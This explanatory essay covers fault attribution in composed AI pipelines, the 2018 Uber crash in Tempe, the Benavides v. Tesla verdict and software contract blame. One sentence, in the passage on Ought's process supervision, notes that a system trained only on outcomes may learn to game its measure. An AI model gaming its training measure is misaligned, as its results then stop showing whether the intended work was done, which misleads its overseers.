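# Attributing fault to individual components when composed AI pipelines fail

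## What it means for one component to be at fault

Many AI products that look like a single system to the customer are composed pipelines, in which several models, tools or services pass work to one another to produce one result. A component is any part of a pipeline that someone can name, replace and supply separately, such as a model, a search tool or a program that checks the work of other parts. An interface is the point where one component hands work to another. The alternative to a pipeline is a monolithic model, a single trained model that does the whole task.

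Fault attribution means identifying which component is responsible for a pipeline's failure and, where possible, the step at which it went wrong. The pipeline's owner needs to know which component to repair, and anyone who lost money wants to know who will pay. Some people think clear divisions between components make attribution easier because an investigator can see where the work went wrong, while others think each division gives people another reason to blame someone else.

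A hypothetical insurer answers claims by letter, using four components from four suppliers. A document reader extracts the policy number, the date of the damage and its cause from the customer's form. A policy retriever finds the policy wording in force on that date. A drafting model writes the reply. A checker holds back the letter if the date of the damage falls outside the dates on the wording. One customer claims for a pipe that burst while the house stood empty, which last year's policy covered but the current one excludes. The retriever supplies last year's policy, the drafting model writes a letter promising payment, and the checker lets it go out.

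### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computing system, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which are near synonyms in everyday English. The field's 2004 taxonomy, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

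In the insurer's case, the failure happens when the letter goes out. The error is the superseded policy, which is in the drafting model's input from the moment the retriever supplies it. The fault is whatever caused the retriever to select that policy, perhaps an index that holds no end dates for old policies. Many errors never reach the outside of a system, as Avižienis and colleagues point out. If the checker had held the letter, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure, and quite possibly nobody would have looked for the fault.

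The word "adjudged" matters because somebody has to decide where to stop asking why. If the index lacks end dates because the insurer never sent them, the fault could be placed in the retriever or in the insurer's data. The taxonomy does not settle which, because it treats every component as a system with components of its own, down to the level where an investigator can see no further structure or has no interest in it. The retriever is a single part to the insurer, but its supplier sees a system with an index, a ranking method and a data feed, any of which might contain the fault. With a monolithic model, the investigation may have to stop at the model itself, because that is the smallest component anyone can name.

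A service can also fail in a way that no inspection of the parts would catch. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Suppose the retriever's contract asked for "the most relevant policy wording" and never mentioned dates. The retriever then did what the contract required, and the fault sits in the contract. (There are accidents in which every part performs to specification.)

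### What an investigator needs

To identify the component at fault, the insurer first needs a trace, which is an ordered record of what each component received, produced and did during the run. The insurer can't tell from the letter alone which component failed, because different failures could have produced the same letter. The reader may have misread the policy number, the retriever may have fetched old wording, or the drafting model may have received the right wording and missed the exclusion.

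A trace lists events, but judging whether a component's output is right or wrong requires a specification of what that component must deliver. Specifications become more necessary when components choose which other components to call. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for AI agents that hand tasks to one another. The framework includes clear specifications of roles and the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability.

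The remaining requirement is counterfactual. A component's error caused the failure if the failure would not have happened without that error. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives the standard version of this test for people, in which someone is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened but for what that person did or failed to do. The example below applies all three requirements to the insurer's pipeline.

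| Component | What its specification required | What the trace shows | Would correcting it alone have prevented the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Extract policy number, date and cause | Extracted all three correctly | Nothing to correct |
| Policy retriever | Supply the policy in force on the date of damage | Supplied last year's policy | Yes |
| Drafting model | Write a reply that follows the supplied policy | Wrote such a reply | Nothing to correct |
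| Checker | Hold any letter whose policy does not match the date | Passed the letter | Yes |

Under the but-for test, both the retriever and the checker are at fault, because correcting either one would have prevented the letter. The test does not rank them. The result for the retriever also assumes that the drafting model would have read the current policy and noticed the exclusion. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the "yes" for the retriever should be "very probably".

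Suppose the document reader also misreads the date and places the damage in last year. The test, applied to one component at a time, now finds none of the three at fault. Correcting only the retriever doesn't stop the letter, because last year's policy is the right one for the date it receives. Correcting only the checker doesn't stop it either, because the two dates it compares match. If only the reader is corrected, the retriever will still supply the old policy and the checker will still pass the letter. The insurer needs a joint repair, a set of corrections that prevents the failure only if they are all made together. Correcting the reader along with either the retriever or the checker would work.

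Thompson calls the human version of this the excuse from alternative cause: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If one person may use the excuse, so may everyone else involved, and then nobody is responsible. The usual fix, which Thompson takes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is to count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action. Without the reader's mistake, for example, the retriever's error would have been necessary. The amended test counts all three components' errors as causes, but the investigator must already know about the other errors to apply it.

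Which component is at fault also depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. Thompson argues that no individual may count as a cause of a broadly described outcome, such as the environmental harm from an oil spill, while somebody may count as a cause of a narrower one, such as the failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling. In the insurer's case, only the retriever is a cause of the superseded policy reaching the drafting model, and only the checker is a cause of the letter with mismatched dates getting past the last safeguard. Two suppliers could each commission an honest investigation and receive opposite answers because they asked about different events.

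### Causing a failure and being to blame for it

Anything that passes the but-for test is one cause among many. Singling it out as *the* cause takes a further judgement, which Thompson, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, says people make partly according to what they had a right to expect. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the rig's crew and still deserve to be cited as one of its main causes, if the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty. For the insurer, the choice depends largely on what each supplier had promised. If the retriever's supplier had warned that its index ran a week behind, the insurer was relying on the checker to cover that week, so the checker is the natural component to name. It would be natural to name the retriever instead if its supplier had guaranteed a current index. Some methods avoid the choice by dividing responsibility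 into numerical shares.

In *What's my role?*, a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI systems, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) distinguish four senses of "responsibility". Role responsibility covers the duties attached to a position. Causal responsibility means only having been a cause. Legal responsibility covers paying compensation or facing punishment, and moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. They report the usual view that causing an outcome is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Legal responsibility has its own rules, and an organisation can owe compensation for something it did not cause.

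So the retriever can be causally responsible for the letter while the blame lies with a person who doesn't appear in the trace, such as an employee of the insurer who forgot to upload the new policy. Software cannot be blamed in this sense. Thompson's conditions for moral responsibility include having acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, and ignorance excuses only when it is not negligent. Ignorance of a particular mistake therefore does not excuse a manager who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An insurer that buys a date checker has shown that it knew the dates might be wrong.

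Blame can also fall on a human operator who did not create the output and may not understand it. Ryan and colleagues call this person a "liability sink". If the insurer had put a claims handler at the end of the pipeline to press "send", that person would be the most visible cause of the letter and probably the least able to have prevented it.

### The problem of many hands

Identifying the person responsible for a faulty component gets harder as more people contribute. Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands and described it in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, that responsibility belongs to whoever is at the top or to everyone collectively, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they could have done otherwise.

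In the later essay, Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm can be larger than the sum of what people did wrong, even after an inquiry has blamed everyone who deserves it. Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation fits together and to change it or recommend changes, so that somebody is answerable for a later disaster. Thompson admits that this involves still more people, though their duties are more precisely defined. The insurer would have to make one named person answerable for how the retriever and the checker work together, which no supplier's contract is likely to do.

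The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating bugs as unavoidable and blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels. No single person inside a company makes all the decisions about its software. Separate groups write separate modules and borrow others from outside the company. Finished programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail in ways that are difficult to tell from a fault in the code.

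*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revisits the four barriers for machine learning. Making even one model takes many people, who frame the problem, collect the data, choose a design, train and compare versions, and monitor the result in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow during model selection, in which case neither the people who collected the data nor those who selected the model produced it alone. Developers also build on general-purpose models that other companies have trained. Each of the insurer's four components may therefore be the product of many hands before the insurer connects them. Cooper and colleagues think the maker of a general-purpose model could bear part of the blame if it did not say clearly what the model was for. They still think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that people can meet.

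Their update of the barrier about bugs makes it harder to establish fault by checking a component against its specification. A conventional program that compares two dates wrongly has a defect, but a trained model has an error rate, and its maker can call any single mistake one of the expected ones. If the checker's supplier promised to catch 98% of mismatched dates, the insurer's letter may be among the other 2%, in which case the supplier kept its promise even though its component let the failure through. To judge a single run, the insurer needs a rule that applies to each letter, because a specification written as a rate cannot show that one output was wrong.

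The number of organisations involved is now partly measurable. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 developers of large models, searched the public web month by month, and used a language model to extract business relationships. Their public dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026 and names about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering. They made the map partly because of the question of where responsibility for harm falls along the chain, for which they cite David Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023). They consider such mapping a necessary step towards accountability, though it is a fairly early one. The map links companies, so it could show that the drafting model's developer rents computing power from a particular cloud provider, but it doesn't record which policy passed through which interface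 on a given day. Public documents also omit private deals, and coverage is densest around the large developers, so a small firm that sells policy retrieval to insurers might not appear.

### The case for building from services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known argument for decomposition in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that very capable AI can consist of many services, each with a bounded task and calling on narrower services, rather than one general agent. Drexler expects such systems to be "neither atomized nor monolithic" and compares them with ordinary software, which engineers define by its functions and interfaces so that people can understand and maintain it.

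Drexler does not expect anyone to understand the inside of each service, because deep learning is opaque and may stay so. He claims that people can still understand what each part does for the whole. Developers can decide what information enters a component and monitor what passes between components. A component cannot pass on information it never had, so if the current policy never entered the drafting model, an investigator can infer that the model could not have quoted the policy's exclusion. Developers can also test a component separately, reuse one that has proved reliable, and set independent components to criticise one another's proposals. In a later post on what he calls the open agency model, Drexler contrasts a single agent, whose plan may be internal and opaque, with an organisation of separate roles, where the plan has to pass between roles in a form that people can read.

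Most of this concerns safety and control, and helps with fault attribution as a by-product. Drexler's retrospective essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* comes closer to the subject. It compares AI systems with human institutions that work through authority, delegation, accountability and review, and holds that a well-designed structure can be trustworthy without a guarantee that every component is reliable. Such a structure is attractive for safety, but it complicates attribution because each added safeguard is one more component that must err before the pipeline fails, and so one more whose repair would have prevented the failure. The insurer's checker is an example, since adding it gave the pipeline a second component that could be at fault.

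The research organisation Ought makes a related argument about training in *The spectrum* (2022). It contrasts supervising outcomes, where developers adjust a system until its final results score well, with supervising process, where they build the system from steps that people understand and judge each step by how well it does its own job. Its main example is a literature review in which the system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one is a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable, discards those that fail, and summarises the rest. Ought favours supervising process because it works for long-term questions where no outcome data exist, and because a system trained only on outcomes may learn to game the measure. This is useful for fault attribution because a step judged by its own job can be wrong by itself.

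A pipeline can be divided into components on a diagram without having such steps. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, contains three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Its developers trained all three together to maximise reward, so, as Ought explains, that network need not represent the game in any way a person could interpret. The same could happen in the insurer's pipeline if the insurer tuned the retriever and the drafting model jointly to produce letters that customers do not dispute. The retriever might begin to select whatever text leads to such letters, and "the policy in force" would no longer describe its job, even though the pipeline would still have four components.

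Ought places Drexler's services between the two poles, since each has a clear role but its developers train it on outcomes. Ought also acknowledges the pressure toward end-to-end training, noting that developers can almost always improve results on any one measure by training the whole system together, and that end-to-end systems outperformed structured ones in vision and language processing. Neither Drexler nor Ought measures how often people find the faulty part. Their arguments rest on analogies with software and institutions, and on reasoning about what separate roles make possible.

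### The case that decomposition dissolves responsibility

The opposing view is based on how knowledge and control are divided among the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, describes a chain that runs from the developer of a model, through one or more firms that adapt it, to a user such as a bank, and then to the person affected by the result. The developer doesn't know how the model will be used, and the user, who does, may never hear of the weaknesses the developer knows about. No party has a complete picture or controls the whole chain.

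Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the user. A supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know it created the risk. The risk may also come from the interaction of two suppliers' technologies and appear only once the system is running. They call the result "accountability fragmentation", citing work on algorithmic supply chains by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023). Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole burden on one member of the chain makes it liable for things it could neither know nor control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but have regulators weigh what each of the others contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

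Much of this is compatible with Drexler, who describes what an investigator could see at the interfaces rather than who is in a position to look. The insurer's pipeline has readable text at every handover, as Drexler's argument requires. But the record of why the retriever selected last year's policy is on its supplier's computers, and the supplier has little reason to share it. Had the insurer bought one monolithic model instead, it could have complained to a single company, but that company might have been unable to say which part of its model had gone wrong. With four suppliers, the insurer can find the two bad steps in an afternoon if it kept the trace, but it may then spend a year establishing which suppliers were responsible for them.

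## The 2018 Uber crash and the log of a modular driving system

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own driving software, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail for readers to trace the failure from one component to the next and ask which corrections would have saved Herzberg's life.

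### How the driving system worked

The car carried cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Path prediction software then estimated each object's path from its label and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Each label came with a goal, so the software usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the motion planner changed the car's speed or steering.

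The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that path prediction stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while they stayed labelled "pedestrian".

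In emergencies, separate rules let the software brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and the delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no sound told the operator that it had begun. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

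The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

### The last six seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

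| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to Herzberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
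| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software combined that history with the goal of ordinary traffic and predicted that she would move along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner generated a path to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. That plan had failed by 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second pause then used up most of the remaining time. Vasquez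 began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only for a planned right turn.

Uber gave investigators the log and a playback of the sensor data. The investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but they depended on Uber for the labels and predicted paths. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

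### Which corrections would have prevented the death

A stable "pedestrian" label would probably have been enough, because path prediction could then have used Herzberg's movement. Keeping her tracking history when the label changed might also have worked, even if the labels were wrong. Nobody seems to have tested these corrections separately. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That software combined several changes, so the simulation shows that they worked together but not which of them was necessary.

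The braking rules are harder to assess. Without the one-second pause, the software would have sounded the alert a second earlier, because the braking it was permitted could not prevent the collision. Vasquez would then have had about 1.2 seconds to react, which was probably not enough. If Uber had kept the pause but allowed hard braking to soften an impact, the brakes would have had only 0.2 seconds to work. After the crash, Uber changed both rules and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that these three changes together would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph, which Herzberg still might not have survived.

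There is better evidence for Volvo's braking system. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with the system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The fault here was at the interface between two companies' components, since Uber could not simply have left Volvo's system on. When it did so after the crash, it first had to move its own radars to another frequency and agree with Volvo which braking command would take priority.

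An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death as well. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact and did not look up for 5 seconds.

The crash therefore had several alternative repairs, or corrections that would each have prevented it. The evidence is strongest for Volvo's braking and an attentive operator, while better classification and better path prediction are plausible. Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk was also a but-for cause.

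### The probable cause and the conviction

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Vasquez, to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not include any software component in its statement of cause, although it criticised several in its findings.

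The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. By that reasoning, the operator's lapse matters more than the classifier's, but Uber's decisions about operators matter too. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier. Supervisors could watch video of the operators but rarely did. When they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 people breaking the phone rule, so Uber had good reason to expect operators to fail.

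The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Criminal responsibility was for prosecutors to decide, and Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. Polk (2019) concluded in a letter, without giving reasons, that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Polk also doubted that the video of the collision showed what a driver would have seen. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about 2 seconds before impact, but when police recreated the scene, an officer in the car could see a person in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

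Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. She is the only person convicted over the crash. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

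The log was less useful for judging Vasquez than for judging the software. She told the NTSB she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at work messages on her company phone while a television show played on her personal one. Records confirm that the show was streaming throughout the trip, but the camera facing her did not show what she was looking at.

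In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish treats the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish notes how quickly attention turned to Vasquez after the crash. Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

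Elish's idea fits this case only partly. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the NTSB's figures suggest that she had a few seconds and a clear view. She also had full control of the brakes, unlike some of the operators Elish describes, who had misleading instruments. The idea better fits what happened to the people at Uber who chose to have one operator, no early alert and little supervision, since none of them was convicted.

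### When every part works as designed

Some accident researchers would object to looking for a faulty part at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. A standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where small faults combined and the control room gave operators misleading information. The engineer Nancy Leveson similarly treats safety in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as a property of the whole system, which designers have to maintain by constraining how its parts behave together. An accident can happen when those constraints are missing, even if every component meets its own requirements.

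Much of the driving system behaved as designed in the Tempe crash. Path prediction discarded the tracking history, as its rules required. The emergency software waited one second as specified, and Volvo's braking stayed off as both companies had agreed. The unstable labels and the loss of history each made the other more harmful, and each braking rule depended on an operator watching. The clearest exception is the classifier, which labelled a person as a vehicle and as a bicycle, although Uber expected such errors from experimental software.

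Perrow's account fits less well, because this interaction seems foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers. But the driving software had no requirement to consider jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal.

A missing requirement is a design fault, and somebody is responsible for it. The dependability taxonomy described earlier also covers systems that meet an inadequate specification. The evidence points to Uber, which knew about the hazard and prepared its staff for it but did not account for it in the software. This conclusion fits Leveson's approach, in which investigators look for whoever should have imposed the constraint.

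It is much less clear which component lacked the requirement to deal with jaywalkers. Uber could reasonably have required the classifier to keep its labels stable, path prediction to remember an object's movement, or the planner to slow down for any unidentified object near the car's lane. Investigators can therefore attribute the omission to Uber with some confidence, but which component they assign it to depends on how they think Uber should have divided the work.

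### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to divide responsibility between a distracted driver and a carmaker. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides died and Angulo was seriously injured.

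In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A civil jury can divide responsibility even when the harm required both parties' conduct. The percentages apply only to McGee and Tesla and do not identify which part of Autopilot was at fault. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer also pointed to the product's name, telling jurors that "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people.

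The two sides also fought over the car's data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. The recovered data indicated that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the collision. Tesla admitted handling the matter badly but denied hiding anything. The investigators in Tempe did not have this problem because Uber gave them its log.

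Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that a company should not face punishment when the jury held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). However, a party with the smaller share of responsibility can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

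Business groups raised an objection closer to the argument about missing requirements. In their brief, they opposed a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, it will be harder to treat a missing safeguard as a defect when other carmakers also lack it. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

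### Modular and end-to-end driving systems

Investigators could trace how the Tempe crash happened because Uber's components passed labels and predicted paths to one another. Some developers have since moved to end-to-end systems, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended this approach in October 2025, arguing that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define well. He accepted that such systems can be difficult to debug, but said this is manageable because the network can also produce outputs people can read, such as a three-dimensional picture of the car's surroundings.

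The Tempe crash offers some support for this view. Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg's successive positions, but a hand-written rule between two components discarded them. An end-to-end network would not have needed that rule. But investigators could find the rule because engineers had written it down, and Uber could then replace it. A readable picture from an end-to-end network is weaker evidence of why a car acted as it did, because the network might depict a pedestrian correctly and still steer for some other reason.

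Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in December 2025 that it trains its components together but keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads, partly so that other software can check the planned driving against them. In January 2026, Nvidia introduced Alpamayo, a family of driving models that produce written reasoning along with a planned path. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would run a more conventional driving system alongside Alpamayo, with decisions that engineers can trace.

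Regulators have mostly avoided choosing between these designs. The US road safety agency's crash-reporting order, amended in June 2025, applies to automated cars whatever their software architecture. Under the draft global rules that a United Nations working party approved in January 2026, manufacturers would have to provide a documented case that their system is safe, but the system would not have to be modular. A manufacturer could comply with both and still be unable to give investigators the kind of step-by-step account that Uber's log provided.

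## Whether explicit interfaces expose the faulty part in ordinary software

After the Tempe crash, investigators could attribute the missing rule about jaywalkers to Uber but not to one component, because nobody had written down which component had to handle jaywalkers. Programmers have worked on this problem for decades. Some write each component's duties into the program, so that the computer can check them during a run and report which component broke them. Others have split large programs into hundreds of small services, which creates many more interfaces without necessarily stating the duties at each one. Both kinds of program are easier to study than AI pipelines because a researcher can plant a known bug and check whether the evidence identifies it.

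### Contracts that assign blame

Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, popularised design by contract. A software contract is a specification that the computer checks whenever one component calls another. It has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the called component must satisfy. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function that accepts whole numbers above 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. The caller is to blame if it passes 5, and the function is to blame if it receives 12 and returns 150.

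Assigning blame gets harder when components pass each other functions, which are pieces of code that the recipient runs later. The recipient can't check a function on arrival, because no general method can determine what a function will return for every input. Findler and Felleisen's system therefore attaches the contract to the function, records which components are bound by it, and checks the function's inputs and outputs each time it runs.

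One of their examples, slightly adapted, has three modules. A storage module keeps functions for later use, and its contract requires every function it receives to turn positive numbers into positive numbers. A pricing module supplies a function that wrongly returns −10 when given 5. The error appears only when a reporting module calls the storage module to run the function on 5. The program then stops inside the storage module, but the system blames the pricing module. An ordinary error message lists only the functions that were running, so it might not have mentioned pricing.

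Findler and Felleisen generalise this with a counting rule. In their notation, (A → B) → C describes a component that takes a function from A to B and returns C. For each condition, the system counts how many arrows have that condition on their left. If the number is even, the component is responsible for the condition, and if it is odd, the component's caller is. A is to the left of two arrows, so the component must run the function only on inputs that satisfy A. B is to the left of one, so the caller must supply a function whose results satisfy B. C is to the left of none, so the component must return a result that satisfies C.

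The rule would also apply to an AI agent that receives a search tool from another supplier. The agent's supplier would be responsible for the queries and the tool's supplier for the results, even if a bad result caused no trouble until much later. But the suppliers would have to accept the rule beforehand. Findler (2002) argues in *Behavioral Software Contracts* that a market for software components needs agreement on how to monitor contracts and assign blame, as well as on what each party owes.

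### What correct blame guarantees

In *Correct Blame for Contracts*, Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues (2011) set the rule that a system may blame a component only if that component controlled the flow of values into the check that failed. They showed that one existing method of checking contracts could break this rule when postconditions run code of their own. Suppose a contract allows a function to receive only positive numbers, but the contract's own postcondition tests that function on 0. Neither component did anything wrong, yet the older method blames one of them. Dimoulas and colleagues instead treat the contract as a third party that can itself be blamed.

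Their method can detect a faulty specification only when the specification contradicts itself. It would not catch a retriever contract that leaves out dates, because such a contract is consistent.

*Complete Monitors for Behavioral Contracts* (Dimoulas, Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen, 2012) introduces a second guarantee, complete monitoring, which requires both correct blame and monitoring of every channel of communication between components. By analogy, an AI pipeline that checked the messages between its agents but ignored the files they share would fall short, because a bad value could pass through a file unchecked.

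### Whether following blame leads to the bug

Neither guarantee means that the blamed component contains the bug. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King et al., 2020) illustrates this with a short program that lists prime numbers. A function called `sift` removes the multiples of a given number, `sieve` applies `sift` repeatedly, and `primes` holds the result. A planted bug makes `sift` leave multiples in the list. Only `primes` has a precise contract, which requires every number to be prime, so the system blames `primes` when 4 turns up.

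A programmer who inspects `primes` finds nothing wrong with it. The programmer then usually writes a stricter contract for `sieve`, which supplies `primes` with its numbers, and reruns the program. The system now blames `sieve`. After the programmer writes a stricter contract for `sift` too, the blame moves to `sift`, where the bug is. Programmers had long relied on this process, known as blame shifting, with little more than anecdotes to support it.

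Lazarek and colleagues tested it on seven programs in the language Racket, each with between 10 and 59 components. They planted one bug at a time with a small change, such as replacing a 0 with a 1 or reversing a condition. They gave every component three alternative contracts: an empty one, one that checked only the type of data, and the strictest they could write with Racket's standard tools. A simulated programmer started from random combinations of these and strengthened the contract of whichever component the system blamed, until there was nothing left to strengthen.

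The researchers followed nearly 44,000 such trails. In six of the seven programs, every trail ended at the component with the bug. In the seventh, which draws floor maps for a game, 276 of 3,728 trails ended at the wrong component.

All 276 had a similar cause. Several of the game's components take numbers from one shared sequence, and the planted bugs changed the order in which they took them. In a simplified version, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 30, and no component may use a number above 10. The first component should take two numbers and the second should take one. The bug makes the first take three, all within the limit, so it passes every check. The second then receives 30 and is blamed. Racket's standard contracts can describe what enters and leaves a component but cannot limit how often it takes from something it shares with other components.

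The overall success rate is above 99%, but it covers only bugs that the strictest contracts could detect. A bug that broke no contract produced no blame to follow. The researchers had also written a strict contract for every component, which is unusual. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications*, a study of how developers use the Code Contracts tool, found that about three-quarters of the contracts only check that some data is present.

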